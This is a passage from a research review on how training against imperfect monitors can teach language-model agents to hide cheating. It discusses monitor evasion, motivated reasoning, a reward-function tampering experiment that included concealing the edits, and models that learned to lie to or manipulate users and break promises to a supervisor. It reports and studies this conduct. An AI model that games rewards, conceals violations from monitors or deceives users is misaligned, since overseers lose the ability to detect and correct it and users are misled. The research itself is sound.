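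Before the penalty, overt cheating paid 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.90, so hiding only wasted effort. The penalty makes hiding worthwhile because d_O − d_K, the share of penalties it avoids, is greater than its cost c (0.5 against 0.05). On solvable tasks the penalty works as intended, since 0.70 is more than 0.60. But the value of honest work falls as the agent becomes less sure that the task has a solution, and concealed cheating pays more when

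w > 1 − 0.60 / 0.70 ≈ 14%.

When the agent knows a task is unsolvable, its only alternative to concealed cheating is giving up, which yields no reward. The penalty then removes cheating only if d_K exceeds 1 − c − k. In this case the monitor would have to catch 90% of concealed cheating, three times its current rate.

As with audits, fewer detections can look like success. Suppose 30% of tasks are unsolvable and the agent can tell which. Before the penalty, it cheats overtly on every task, and the monitor flags 80% of episodes. Afterwards, it works honestly on the solvable tasks and hides its cheating on the rest. The monitor catches 30% of hidden cheating, so it flags 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of episodes. Flags fall by almost 90%, but the agent cheats as often as before on the unsolvable tasks. If the agent can't tell the tasks apart, it assigns w = 30% to each and hides its cheating on all of them,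 and flags still fall from 80% to 30%.

### How long a patch seems to work

Payoffs determine which action eventually prevails, but not how soon. In Hochberg's main model, an action spreads in proportion to its current frequency and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If y_O and y_K are the frequencies of overt and concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks when the penalty starts, concealed cheating overtakes overt cheating after a time

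τ = ln(y_O / y_K) / [s q (d_O − d_K − c)],

where s is the learning rate and q the share of unsolvable tasks. With s = 2.5 and q = 0.3, this takes 13.6 units of time if overt cheating starts out 99 times as common, and 20.5 units if it starts out 999 times as common. Making concealment ten times rarer delays it by only half.

Neural networks can take much longer to reach the predicted outcome. Hochberg trained a small network with a policy-gradient method, using parameters that favoured concealment more strongly than those above. When concealed cheating made up about 1% of behaviour at the start, it took over after a median of 250 updates. At 0.3% it needed 1,950 updates, and at 0.1% it needed 18,450, and in 7 of the 20 runs at 0.1% it had still not taken over after 20,000. A developer who stops training early might therefore never see the predicted outcome, and one who trains longer might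 see a patch fail after it seemed to have worked. In simulations where 30% of tasks were unsolvable and the network could not tell which, it first became honest on nearly every task and only later began to cheat covertly on all of them.

### Three responses to cheating

Hochberg compares the penalty with two other responses. The developer can remove the reward for all cheating, detected or not, for instance by making the test files read-only and scoring the agent's code on tests it never sees. Or the developer can keep the penalty and also reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is unsolvable.

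| Action | No response | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Giving up, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Once cheating earns nothing, hiding it only lowers the agent's reward further. On unsolvable tasks the agent gives up cheating slowly, because each attempt lowers its reward by only 0.05, though nothing in training favors hiding the attempts. However, developers fix only the flaws they know about. If their monitors reveal only some flaws, repeated fixes may leave the agent with those the monitors don't detect.

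Rewarding reports changes the comparison on unsolvable tasks, where the penalty fails. Suppose a report earns 0.8, and the developer checks a share σ of reports and gives no reward for those it finds to be false. The expected reward for a report is then 0.8 × [1 − σ(1 − w)], so the agent's best action depends on σ.

| Share of reports checked | Works honestly when w is | Cheats covertly when w is | Reports failure when w is |
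| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Never | Never | Any value |
| 20% | Below 7% | Never | Above 7% |
| 29% | Below 14% | Never | Above 14% |
| 50% | Below 14% | 14% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 100% | Below 14% | 14% to 75% | Above 75% |

If the developer checks too few reports, the agent collects the reward for reporting tasks as unsolvable even when it could have solved them. Too many checks push it back to covert cheating on tasks it is unsure about, because a sincere report might turn out to be wrong and earn nothing. Even when the developer checks the best share of reports, 29%, the agent gives up on every task it thinks is more than 14% likely to be unsolvable, including many it could have solved. The developer also can't calculate the best share from the monitor's flags, because that share depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

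When Hochberg introduced the penalty and the reward for reporting together in the simulations, a network that used the same weights for all tasks was still cheating covertly in 50 of 100 runs after 8,000 updates, compared with 4 of 100 when each kind of task had its own network. He suggests that practice on solvable tasks, where reports are false and earn less reward than doing the work, suppressed reporting on all tasks before the network could learn it. When the reward for reporting was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reports.

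According to Hochberg, OpenAI is now expanding its graders to reward models for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. It also leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample, because penalising those samples could select for concealment. In the worked case, a developer who only left rewards unchanged would keep rewarding overt cheating at 0.95, but would still detect 80% of it.

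### Larger fines and more monitors

Adding a fine φ to the lost reward makes cheating less common, but makes the cheating that remains more likely to be covert. With φ = 1, concealed cheating yields more than honest work only when w exceeds 57%, instead of 14%. But overt cheating now yields −0.65 and concealed cheating 0.30, so the advantage of hiding rises from 0.45 to 0.95.

To remove concealed cheating from unsolvable tasks, the fine must satisfy

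φ(d_K − f) > 1 − d_K − k − c,

where f is the probability that the monitor wrongly flags an episode without cheating. If f is zero, a fine of more than twice the reward is enough. At f = 5% the fine must exceed 2.4 times the reward, and it then also reduces the value of honest work on a solvable task from 0.70 to 0.53. If the monitor flags innocent episodes as often as concealed cheating (f = 30%), no fine works. In Hochberg's own example, where the monitor catches only 10% of concealed cheating, the required fine is 8.7 times the reward without false alarms and 17.4 times with a 5% rate. His result agrees with Gans and Holden's that severe penalties deter if evidence survives concealment, but the developer has to choose the fine without knowing d_K.

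Adding monitors also raises detection. Seven independent monitors that each catch 30% of concealed cheating would together catch 92%, enough to make it unprofitable here. But if all the monitors miss the same 20% of concealed cheating, then no number of them can catch more than 80%, and the payoff from concealed cheating stays at 0.10 or higher.

Hochberg also proposes keeping one monitor out of training. In the case where 30% of episodes contain concealed cheating, a separate monitor that catches 60% of it would flag 18% of episodes, while the training monitor flags 9%. If the penalty had removed the cheating, both figures would be close to zero. The comparison assumes that the two monitors are equally good at detecting overt cheating and raise false alarms equally often. It also fails if the tricks that evade the training monitor also evade the separate one, because the two then agree while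 the cheating continues.

### The reanalysis of 266 training runs

Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs from the Obfuscation Atlas project to test how far developers can trust a low monitor score. In these runs, the language models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT wrote code and earned reward for passing one visible test, while the researchers held back further tests. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scored each answer for signs of deception, and high scores reduced the reward. Hochberg measured the gap between the share of answers that passed the visible test and the share that passed all tests.

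In 119 of the runs, the trained model's average probe score was 0.1 or less, yet 75 of these runs had gaps of more than 10 percentage points. Scoring the same answers with the original model's activations, which training had not altered, flagged 52 of the 119 runs, including 42 of the 75 with gaps above 10 points. Of the 67 runs that looked clean on both checks, 33 had gaps above 10 points, including 19 with gaps above 30.

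These results confirm that a low score is a poor guide to behaviour. Large gaps were rarer at higher penalties, so the results do not show that penalties increase hidden cheating.

| Probe penalty | Runs | Runs with gaps above 30 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| 1 | 86 | 46 (53%) |
| 3 | 90 | 31 (34%) |
| 10 | 90 | 13 (14%) |

Ordinary mistakes can cause failures on the extra tests, so a gap does not necessarily mean deliberate cheating. The models' activations also drifted during training without any penalty, so a falling score does not prove that the penalty taught evasion. How firmly training held the model to its original behaviour had a strong effect too, and all 33 of the large gaps among the runs that looked clean came from training that held it only weakly. The penalties in these runs applied from the start and varied with the probe's score, but Hochberg's theory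 concerns a penalty added after a failure, so the runs neither confirm nor refute it. Nobody has measured, in a real language model, the detection probabilities and costs that the theory depends on.

Other experiments fit the theory's claim about accuracy. Hochberg cites work by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, who penalised language models when a lie detector flagged their responses. The models learned to evade a less accurate detector and deceived in over 85% of responses, but they answered honestly when the detector was more accurate. Training against a monitor can therefore work, and the dispute is about how good the monitor has to be.

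### Rules that become prices

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that even with an excellent monitor, reward can teach an agent a rule only as a penalty for breaking it. Drivers who treat a speed limit this way slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it, because they expect a fine only where the camera can catch them. An agent that learned confidentiality from penalties weighs a secret against the profit from revealing it, which a person who takes confidentiality seriously doesn't do.

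A penalty can fail to prevent violations in two ways. First, a large enough gain can outweigh it. An agent that has learned to treat disclosing a secret as a loss of 3 will keep the secret when disclosure would win a deal worth 1, but reveal it when the deal is worth 10, even if it is certain that someone will notice. Second, training penalizes only the violations that someone notices.

Baum and colleagues give the example of an email agent that negotiates deals and must not disclose private messages. Suppose that in 100 training episodes it can close 90 deals honestly, and that disclosure would close the other 10 but would go unnoticed in only 2. An agent that never discloses closes 90 deals. An agent that discloses only in those 2 episodes closes 92, and its training record looks no worse. The more training rewards closing a deal, the stronger the pressure to behave like the second agent.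 They call this goal pressure, and think that reducing it, for example by also rewarding honest reports of failure, would make violations rarer.

Without those 2 episodes, both agents would earn the same reward. Training would then give no reason to expect one over the other, and other influences on the network could favour the honest one. Baum and colleagues accept that something like a firm rule might emerge inside a network. They object that training does not select for it and that no behavioural test could confirm it, since a model that behaves well when it seems unobserved may have recognised the test. They conclude that for rules that no gain should outweigh, developers should make violations impossible, such as through access controls, rather than rely on the agent's choice. This works only for violations that someone can specify in advance.

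### Rules that become obstacles

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, Metger and Bengio, 2026) examines how such training affects the way an agent interprets its instructions. The agent in the paper earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents acted against instructions they appeared to understand, prompted the work.

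An agent can treat a rule as evidence of what its operators want or as an obstacle. Suppose the rule forbids emailing files out of the test environment. One agent infers that the operators want the files to stay inside, so it doesn't upload them to a website either. Another notes that email is monitored and uploads the files instead. Both avoid the penalty for sending email, but the second agent earns more reward if the mission requires getting the files out and the monitor rarely notices uploads.

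Baum, Metger and Bengio argue that reward optimisation can favour the second reading whenever breaking a safety instruction has a higher expected reward, after penalties, than following it. This is almost the reverse of an assistance game, in which the agent gains by treating whatever the human says as information about a shared goal. Here the agent may fully understand what the operators intend, but that understanding increases its reward only by helping it predict what they will check.

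Their conclusion depends on the balance of rewards, which developers can change. If honest work earns more reward than any violation, the agent loses nothing by treating the rule as evidence. In Hochberg's terms, the argument applies to tasks on which w is above the threshold, and these may be common when developers train agents on problems at the limit of the agents' ability.

### Motivated reasoning

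Language models often write out their reasoning before they act. Baum, Metger and Bengio argue that reward can favour motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance, even when training directly scores only the action and not the reasoning.

The mechanism is easy to see in a small example. Before a task that it can complete only by breaking a rule, a model reasons in one of three ways:

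- In 94.9% of cases it concludes that the rule applies, and stops.
- In 5% it finds a reason why the rule does not apply here, and breaks it.
- In 0.1% it concludes that the rule applies, and breaks it anyway.

Stopping gets a reward of 0, and breaking the rule gets 0.60 on average, the same as concealed cheating in the earlier case. Training makes the second and third patterns more frequent because both lead to breaking the rule. They get the same reward, so in Hochberg's model the ratio of excuses to open defiance stays at 50 to 1. Eventually the trained model breaks the rule every time, and in 98% of cases it writes an excuse first. Excuses become the more common pattern because earlier training had made open defiance rare.

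In an early experiment reported in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained models with rewards that conflicted with a constitution, a written list of principles the models were supposed to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the constitution, the prompt and the reasoning, and rated how motivated the reasoning was from 1 to 5. As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and their reasoning was rated more motivated on all tasks. Howe and Carroll warn that motivated reasoning can persuade a monitor that reads it, which would also lower the detection probability.

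*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) extends the finding to models that had learned their principles through training and no longer had them in the prompt. When the researchers rewarded these models for answering harmful requests, the models seemed to remember their rules but narrowed them, for example by reasoning that the user was "just asking for an analysis". A comparison model without character training, gpt-oss-20b, often gave no justification. The character-trained models' excuses could help a monitor notice when a model is arguing its way out of a rule. The principles also had some lasting effect. After training that rewarded hacking, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on a set of unfamiliar text tasks.

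*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that models generally regard rules as obstacles. It tested seven models on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five of them cheated, in 88% of episodes overall, and their reasoning resembled the excuses that criminologists have recorded from offenders. Some called the tests "the source of truth", and some treated the prohibition as a rule for "the normal case". Adding one sentence that stated which instruction had priority ended the cheating in all 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent reported the conflict. Agents looking for a way round the rule would be expected to keep cheating. These models seem to have used a real ambiguity, so clearer instructions may prevent a good deal of motivated reasoning. They would not help much where the instruction is already clear and breaking it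 is still rewarded.

### Good behaviour confined to safety training

Developers also train models directly to behave safely. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning in current systems. One rewards correct answers that a program can check, another rewards completing tasks with tools, and the third, alignment training, rewards behaviour that human raters, or models of them, approve of. If what models learn in alignment training carried over to the other two, it could outweigh the incentive to break rules.

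Baum, Metger and Bengio reply that an agent able to tell alignment training from task training can learn to respect rules only during alignment training. Suppose half of all training episodes are safety exercises, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for following the rule and 0 for breaking it. The other half are missions that are impossible within the rules, where it gets 0 for following them and 0.60 for covertly breaking them.

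| Policy | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Always follow the rules | 0.50 |
| Always break them | 0.30 |
| Follow them only in safety exercises | 0.80 |

If the agent cannot tell the two kinds of episode apart, it cannot use the third policy, and following the rules is best as long as safety exercises make up more than 37.5% of training. If it can tell them apart, adding more safety exercises never makes following the rules on missions the better choice. The same model could then explain a safety rule correctly in conversation and ignore it during a task. Hochberg cites a case from Anthropic in which, after standard safety training, models that had learned to hack their rewards behaved well in chat-like evaluations but remained misaligned on tasks that required them to act.

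Baum, Metger and Bengio add that further training can make matters worse by teaching the agent to evade the monitor better. Hochberg's formulas give an idea of how fast this could happen. If the other numbers stay the same, the agent conceals its cheating on more tasks as it gets better at hiding.

| Concealed cheating detected | Payoff of concealed cheating | Agent cheats covertly when w is |
| --- | --- | --- |
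| 70% | 0.20 | Above 71% |
| 50% | 0.40 | Above 43% |
| 30% | 0.60 | Above 14% |
| 10% | 0.80 | Any value |

A better monitor reverses this for a while, and then the agent adapts again. Baum, Metger and Bengio describe a cat-and-mouse game that people might have to win every time if the agents are capable enough to do serious harm. They want a method under which more training makes a system safer.

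### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a method that does not reward a system for the consequences of its outputs. They work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio leads, and elsewhere. Their system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true, given the evidence. They call the predictor disinterested because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

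The difference between predicting and acting matters when a prediction can make itself true. Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of whether it will fail. If the forecast is failure, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 95% of the time. If the forecast is survival, the bank survives 80% of the time. A forecaster rewarded when its published forecast comes true does best by predicting failure. It has good reason to believe that forecast, but it also chooses the outcome by publishing it.

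To prevent this, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify consequence-invariant training. The predictor learns by removing inconsistencies among its probabilities, and no feedback from its deployed outputs enters its training or influences which version developers select next. It can still predict how people will react to a forecast, or how a deceptive agent would plan, because these are facts about the world. But it never becomes more likely to give an answer because that answer had a good effect. When users need an agent, separate, inspectable code proposes actions, and the predictor decides which may go ahead.

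This removes the incentive in Hochberg's model, because no reward depends on a monitor's verdict. It also goes further than MONA, which still trains the agent on an overseer's approval. But Bengio and his co-authors trace current misbehaviour both to rewards and to the imitation of text written by people who had goals of their own.

A model can learn habits by imitating another model that acquired them through reward. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) trained student models to imitate the reasoning and answers of a model that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes to rationalise breaking a rule against them. The students began to rationalise too, without receiving any reward. This could happen even when the imitated examples contained no rule that any answer would have broken. A growing share of text comes from models trained on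 rewards, so a predictor that imitated it could learn their rationalisations as well as their knowledge. The design tries to avoid this by estimating whether a statement is true rather than what someone would write next.

In his summary of an interview with Bengio from April 2026, Rob Wiblin mentions critics who doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper, or who expect it to arrive too late, given how fast leading systems are advancing and how much developers spend on them. Bengio believes developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

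### Saying what the judges would believe

A predictor can give false answers even when it has no stake in the outcome. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes how. Latent knowledge is information a model has inferred internally but does not include in its answers.

In one thought experiment, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, and a model predicts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions. To predict well, the model has to represent what happens inside the vault. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The images look normal, but the model may represent the theft because it has to predict the next images. The owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is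 the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where they know the answer.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator reports whether the model represents the diamond as present. A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers as long as the judges are right, but when the picture covers the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

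Mistakes in the training labels make things worse. Suppose judges label 1,000 cases and are fooled in 10 of them. The translator agrees with 990 labels and the simulator with all 1,000. If each hypothesis allows a 1% chance that any label differs from its prediction, the labels favour the simulator by a factor of 99¹⁰, or about 10²⁰. A learner that weighed only these two hypotheses by Bayes' rule would end up almost certain of the wrong one.

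Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a conceivable case in which each of many possible solutions would fail. Better-informed judges would make fewer errors, but a reporter could then learn to simulate those judges. A preference for simple reporters might favour the translator, unless the model represents the world so differently from a person that translating is more complex than simulating a person. These cases show that both a translator and a human simulator could give good answers to questions people can check, but they do not establish that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

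This problem can arise even though the reporter learns from fixed labels, with no reward for outcomes and no goal of deceiving anyone. So the training rule that makes Scientist AI disinterested does not by itself prevent it. The second part of the design could help, because its predictor estimates the probability of statements given all the evidence. An ideal reasoner would treat the label "the diamond is there" as evidence of what a judge believed, attribute the 10 mistaken labels to the picture over the camera, and conclude that the diamond was probably not there, despite the label.

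To reach that answer, the predictor must interpret "the diamond is in the vault" as a claim about the diamond, not about the judges' opinion of it. Labels alone can't settle which is meant, for the same reason that a robot couldn't learn from feedback alone whether Alice means what she says. Researchers have to build in either a prior assumption about how labels arise or examples in which they know the judges were wrong. A reward computed from an agent's beliefs has the same problem.

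A human simulator would do less harm if it were disinterested. An agent rewarded for convincing its judges has a reason to put the picture in front of the camera. A disinterested predictor that had learned the wrong meaning would repeat its judges' mistakes but have no reason to cause any. If one plan in 10,000 would fool it, someone who asked about a single ordinary plan would very rarely get a false answer.

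That protection weakens when the predictor is used to decide what an agent may do. Suppose the agent's code generates 10,000 independent plans and carries out the one the predictor rates highest. If each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling the predictor, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The code will choose such a plan if it looks better than every honest one. The predictor then has much the same problem as Hochberg's monitor, because searching for highly rated plans selects for the predictor's errors even though nobody has trained the agent to evade it.

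## Whether trained models pursue reward

The arguments about tampering, audits and penalties all start from which behaviour earns the most reward. That is enough for some of them, as in Hochberg's model, where concealed cheating spreads because training reinforces it, whatever the network is trying to do. Other arguments hold only if the trained system also cares about reward. One example is the argument that an agent might work honestly now so that it can seize control of its reward later. Such an agent is planning for a reward it has never received, so training can't have reinforced that plan directly.

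Researchers disagree about whether training produces agents that pursue reward. A model that scores well may be pursuing reward itself, the approval of its grader (the person or program that scores its work), or the completion of the task. Or it may just have habits that training reinforced. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the designers want, all four possibilities look the same.

### The case that reward builds habits

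*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Alex Turner (2022) for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. The argument is that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, none of which is about the button.

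If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. Its decisions come from routines that steer it towards putting rubbish in bins, and pressing the button would only train it to press the button again. A robot that cared about tidiness and understood this would avoid the button, because pressing it would make its future self collect less rubbish.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning agent will learn the policy that earns the most reward, including any reward from tampering. But they typically assume that the agent tries every action in every state, or that it already knows what each action leads to. If such a guarantee applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to take it. Real agents explore far less. A model that tampers in one episode per million has only about a 10% chance of tampering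 at least once in 100,000 episodes, and training can't reinforce tampering until it happens.

Training selects for models that get high reward, and it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who use contraception.

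None of this rules out agents that maximise reward. AIXI does so by definition, and so does any program that explicitly searches for high-reward plans. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reason about agents of this kind, which form hypotheses about where their reward comes from and act on them. Their argument could be valid and still not apply to a network that acts from learned habits. However, a simple training algorithm can produce a network that plans internally, so we can't tell from the algorithm alone which kind of agent it has produced.

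The case for habits is weaker for language models than for the robot. The robot starts with no concept of reward, and by the time it could form one, it would already have other goals. A language model's training text covers reinforcement learning before the model goes through any, and includes many stories about machines that will do anything for reward. If the model sometimes reasons about how a grader will score its answer, and those answers score better, training strengthens that reasoning just as it strengthens the robot's interest in rubbish.

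### Learning not to get caught

A more pessimistic reply is that reward does strengthen whatever came before it, but that this could include deception when the reward depends only on behaviour. Nearly all rewards used in training depend only on behaviour, since they score an agent's text, code or results. Such rewards can penalise lying only when it is detected.

Suppose an agent tells 100 lies in training and the overseer catches 90. The 90 penalties could teach the agent either that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad. The 10 uncaught lies, which were rewarded, fit only the second lesson. Further training in which some lies go uncaught adds more evidence for that lesson.

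If developers set up honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and penalise the agent whenever it takes one, the agent could learn to recognise honeypots instead of learning to follow the rules. Similarly, a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times learns which escape attempts fail, but will still leave if the guards are gone and the door is open. Learning algorithms also pick up exceptions easily, such as that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue, so it does not help much that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice".

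This reply doesn't require the agent to want reward. An agent that wants to write an excellent scientific paper could also benefit from secretly acquiring more computers. The pessimistic conclusion is that a sufficiently capable agent would copy itself out of the laboratory and gather power if it were sure of getting away with it. The argument applies mainly to systems whose abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning rather than imitating text.

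One objection is that a reward covers only what happened over a limited period, so training reinforces only schemes that succeed within it, and so far these periods have been short. But people make plans that reach well beyond anything they have been rewarded for. A ten-year-old, for example, can be set on a thirty-year career plan. The periods may also grow as developers train agents on longer projects. The objection is fairly strong as an account of what training directly reinforces, but it is less informative about how an agent that can plan will extend what it has learned.

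Critics also object that an imperfect overseer is enough if the agent can't systematically exploit its mistakes. In the example, if each undetected lie earns a reward of 1 and each detected lie a reward of −1, the 100 lies total −80. The agent therefore does better by never lying, unless it can tell in advance which ten lies will go undetected. Developers might keep oversight this reliable by using each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next, more capable one.

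The pessimist can answer that good oversight stops the agent from misbehaving but doesn't change what it would do if it were certain of success. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because an agent under good oversight would seldom be certain.

If the problem is that rewards depend only on behaviour, designers could try rewarding what happens inside the model. But by the same reasoning, the model would then learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Researchers who defend the pessimistic argument concede that it applies to at least some rewards of this kind, including rewards for curiosity.

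### Editing the reward function

The first experiments tested whether models that learn to game one task go on to cheat in more serious ways. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then tested the model in a setting it was never trained in, where it had access to what they presented as its own training code, including the function that computed its reward.

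The model edited the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and in seven of those 45 it also altered a test that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful made none in 100,000 trials, compared with about 137 expected at the first model's rate. Training away the flattery greatly reduced the edits but didn't eliminate them, and adding ordinary harmlessness training made no significant difference.

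These rates come from a setting that made tampering easy. The researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad for its reasoning. Anthropic made no claim about how often models in everyday use would tamper.

The published transcripts also show that many of the edits were less sinister than one would think from the numbers. The user had asked how many training episodes there had been. The only relevant file contained a function that returned −10 whatever the model did, which no working training system would use. In many transcripts the model concluded that the function was broken and tried to repair it, often telling the user. In one, it set its reward to 15 and wrote several lines of nonsense because every action now scored the same. It then went back to the original question, which a model that cared only about reward would have had no reason to do.

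One researcher labelled 25 of the transcripts and judged that 14 showed a bad motive and six were clearly malign and hidden from the user. If the rest were similar, about 25 of the 45 edits had a bad motive, and about 11 were clearly malign and hidden. Both estimates are above the zero in the comparison group, so the main finding holds, but these lower counts are much weaker evidence that the model was pursuing reward.

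The experimenters replied that the edits were objectionable whatever the reason, because the user had asked only for a number. They also suggested that the model might have learned to make excuses, since part of its earlier reward came from a model of human preferences that could give plausible explanations a high score. But similar explanations appeared in runs without that part of the reward. They revised the paper to say that the model made several of the seven concealed edits because it was confused while honestly attempting the task.

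The low rate of tampering, 0.14%, supports the view that reward doesn't automatically become a model's goal. But at that rate, a model exploring during training would still tamper about 137 times in 100,000 episodes, which gives training plenty to reinforce if tampering raises reward. The experiment never rewarded the edits, so it doesn't show how quickly they would have spread if rewarded.

### Learning which users to manipulate

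Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did reward the bad behaviour indirectly, through its effect on users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

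In one of four settings, the user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip so that the user would drop it. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for users with problems such as addiction. Users who wanted encouragement to continue gave the model good ratings when it encouraged them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

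More surprisingly, when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and give the rest appropriate advice. The background descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other descriptions implied independence. The model had a small incentive to adapt its advice to the user, because doing so satisfies all users instead of the 98% who would be satisfied if everyone got good advice.

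Standard tests of flattery and toxicity often showed little change, even though the model had become manipulative. Mixing safety examples into training improved its results on these tests more than its behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The training relied on random variation in the model's answers, without deliberate search for better strategies. Even if a model almost never produces a behaviour at the start, it can still reach it through small steps that each earn slightly better ratings. So an agent's failure to explore prevents only behaviour that no such series of steps leads to. Lying to a user is evidently easier to reach this way than editing a reward function.

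These results don't show that the model wanted good ratings, since it could have learned a habit of agreeing with users who sound dependent. When Williams and colleagues gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad, they found some reasoning that looked like strategic manipulation, but most of the distorted reasoning justified whatever training had rewarded. Testing whether ratings were the goal would require convincing the model that dependent users now reward blunt advice and seeing whether it changes its answers.

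### When hacking spreads to other tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, a setting closer to how developers train real products. According to Højmark and colleagues, rewarding models for behaviour their developers didn't intend led to misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in the training, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

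Højmark and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. But a model could also learn from its own record that it is the kind of system that cheats, and then act that way in other situations, even without a grader. Results from a countermeasure called inoculation prompting give this second explanation some support. During training, developers instruct the model to misbehave in the way the reward favours, so that a hack counts as doing what they asked. The hack still earns reward, but the misbehaviour spreads less. What a model learns from a reward therefore seems to depend partly on how the model interprets the rewarded act. The countermeasure works only in part, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

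### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI looked for a more direct test. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

A capable model may disbelieve a prompt that states the grader's preference, or recognise it as a test, so the researchers instead trained models on invented news articles, memos and academic papers. These documents described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. They never described how AI models behave, so a model couldn't simply copy behaviour it had read about.

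One such belief isn't enough. A model that switches to double quotation marks may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The documents therefore also said that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred single ones. A second copy of the model trained on the reverse. If R is the share of outputs with a feature f, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f).

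A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the models, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Training had moved this model towards users, but not enough to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

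They then tried two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents mentioned none of the hacks these models had learned, which suggests the training taught them more than a few specific hacks.

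### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, though the growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

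The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model could finish its programming work only by using a tool that it first had to promise a supervisor never to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column divides the odds of breaking it in the first condition by the odds in the second.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Ratio of odds |
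| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

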